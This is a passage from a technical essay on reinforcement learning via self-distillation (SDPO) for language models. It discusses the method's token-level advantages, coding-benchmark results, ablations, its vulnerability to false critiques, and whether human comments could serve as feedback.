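Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't need a second attempt. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), has the policy reread its existing attempt with the feedback $f$ in view. At each position $t$, the model gives one set of probabilities for the next token without the feedback and another set with it. Training moves the first set toward the second:

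$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The update treats the probabilities with feedback as fixed. Every possible next token $v$ gets its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, having given 1859 a probability of 60% and 1869 a probability of 30%. With the feedback "wrong year" in its context, it gives 1859 only 5% and 1869 90%. The advantages are −2.5 for 1859 and 1.1 for 1869. If the feedback doesn't change the probabilities in a passage on trade in the same response, the advantages there are zero. Text2Grad needs a trained reward model to mark the incorrect phrase, whereas this method locates it by comparing the policy's own predictions with and without the feedback.

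SDPO could also help with omissions, where the response contains no phrase to mark. If the model is told that response A leaves out the effect on trade, it might give a higher probability to a token that begins a sentence about trade at the point where A ends. It would learn only to begin that sentence, because the rest isn't in A, but in later attempts it could begin the sentence and get feedback on what it writes next.

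All the feedback in these experiments came from programs or from the policy itself. The main test used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After a failed attempt, the policy saw the error message or failed test, plus a correct solution from another of its attempts at the problem if there was one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. It reached 42.7% with training on successful responses written with the feedback in view, a method close to Scheurer and colleagues'.

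Hübotter and colleagues point out that their policy's 48.8% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard. That comparison isn't fair, because their policy seems to have trained on the same 131 problems used for the final score, with half of the final tests available during training. The comparison with GRPO is fair because GRPO had the same help.

A further experiment measured what each kind of feedback contributed after 60 training steps.

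| What the model saw when rereading | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Program output | 39.9% |
| One of its own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus its original attempt in the prompt | 44.5% |

Program output alone did no better than GRPO, which finished at 41.2% after a somewhat longer run. When combined with a correct solution, program output added nearly 6 points. An error message shows what went wrong but, unlike a working program, doesn't show how to fix it. Human comments may have the same limitation, since "B gives the wrong year" doesn't include the right one.

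Both the feedback and the token-by-token advantages helped. With SDPO's advantages averaged over each response, so that all its tokens shared one value as in GRPO, the policy still beat GRPO but did worse than with full SDPO. A similar comparison on chat responses would show how much of a rationale's benefit comes from giving different tokens different advantages.

SDPO can also work without written feedback, by using the policy's successful attempts to correct its failed ones. On four science subjects and a tool-use task, with two base models, it beat GRPO in seven of ten comparisons, and its responses were less than a third as long on average. Some of SDPO's success therefore comes from making better use of examples rather than from written feedback.

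### Wrong critiques and critiques the policy can't use

The methods differ in whether anything checks that a critique was helpful. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that a canal opened in 1849. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, the policy might repeat the error in its second attempt, but a reward that checks the date would score that attempt low, and training would make it less likely. A reward model that can't detect the wrong date wouldn't penalize the error.

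Predicting critiques has no such protection, because the policy trains on the critic's words whether or not they are right. SDPO's basic loss also lacks it because it doesn't include a reward. If the false comment makes 1849 more likely when the policy rereads, training makes 1849 more likely on the next first attempt. The coding experiments barely tested this weakness because error messages are seldom false. The researchers warn that misleading feedback could prevent learning.

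Mixing in GRPO's advantages would restore some protection against false feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tried a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO, though they were worried about weak models. The mixture clearly beat SDPO alone with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and did slightly worse with the 8-billion-parameter version.

A small model may be unable to act on good feedback. SDPO outperformed GRPO by a wide margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and slightly with the smaller ones, but it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Song and colleagues' self-distillation has a similar limit. If every first and second attempt fails, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from self-distillation even when the critique is perfect. It can still learn by predicting the critique.

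But a policy can sometimes learn from feedback even when one round isn't enough to solve the problem. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one very hard coding problem at a time. For 78% of the hard problems, the initial model's success rate was zero even after feedback on a single attempt. SDPO still found a solution to the nine hardest in 53.2% of runs within 2,750 attempts. Repeated sampling without training found one in 41.5% of runs, and a long conversation that kept adding feedback to the prompt found one in 35.6%. Small corrections at individual tokens can evidently add up before the policy has produced a single success, at least when a program provides reliable feedback after every attempt.

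### What it would take to use people's comments

These methods need comments on new responses, which old annotations don't provide. Song and colleagues' policy wrote 256 first attempts per training step, and one of their maths examples comes from step 1,290. By then the critic could have had as many as 330,000 attempts to comment on, about four times the number of responses with human feedback in HelpSteer3. Hiring people to write that many comments for one training run would be impractical. A critic trained on the HelpSteer3 comments could replace them, but the policy would then be learning from predictions again.

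Self-distillation through a second attempt could use the original comments, because the policy can revise a response it didn't write. A developer could show the current policy an old HelpSteer3 response with the comment someone wrote about it, ask for a revision, and train the policy to write that revision from the prompt alone. The comment would still be accurate because it would be paired with the response it describes. But the comments would become less useful as the policy improved, because they would describe mistakes it made less often. Neither of the 2026 studies tried this.

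SDPO is harder to adapt because it needs feedback on the attempt it is correcting. A developer could keep only the comments that state a general requirement, such as explaining the effect on trade, much as RLBFF turned comments into criteria.

Chat responses also lack the automatic checks available for the puzzles and coding problems. For an essay, Song and colleagues' method would need a reward model to judge whether the revision was better, and SDPO would need another way to choose good attempts as examples. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO works for open-ended writing. After training on code, Qwen3-8B's score on Arena Hard v2's creative-writing prompts fell from 13.7 to 11.1.

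Testing whether human comments are worth collecting would require training the same policy separately on comments from people, from a large model and from a model no stronger than the policy, all about the same responses. The instructions to annotators would also matter. Writing "it opened in 1869, not 1859" takes a few seconds longer than writing "wrong year", but a policy that hasn't learned the date can use only the longer comment.
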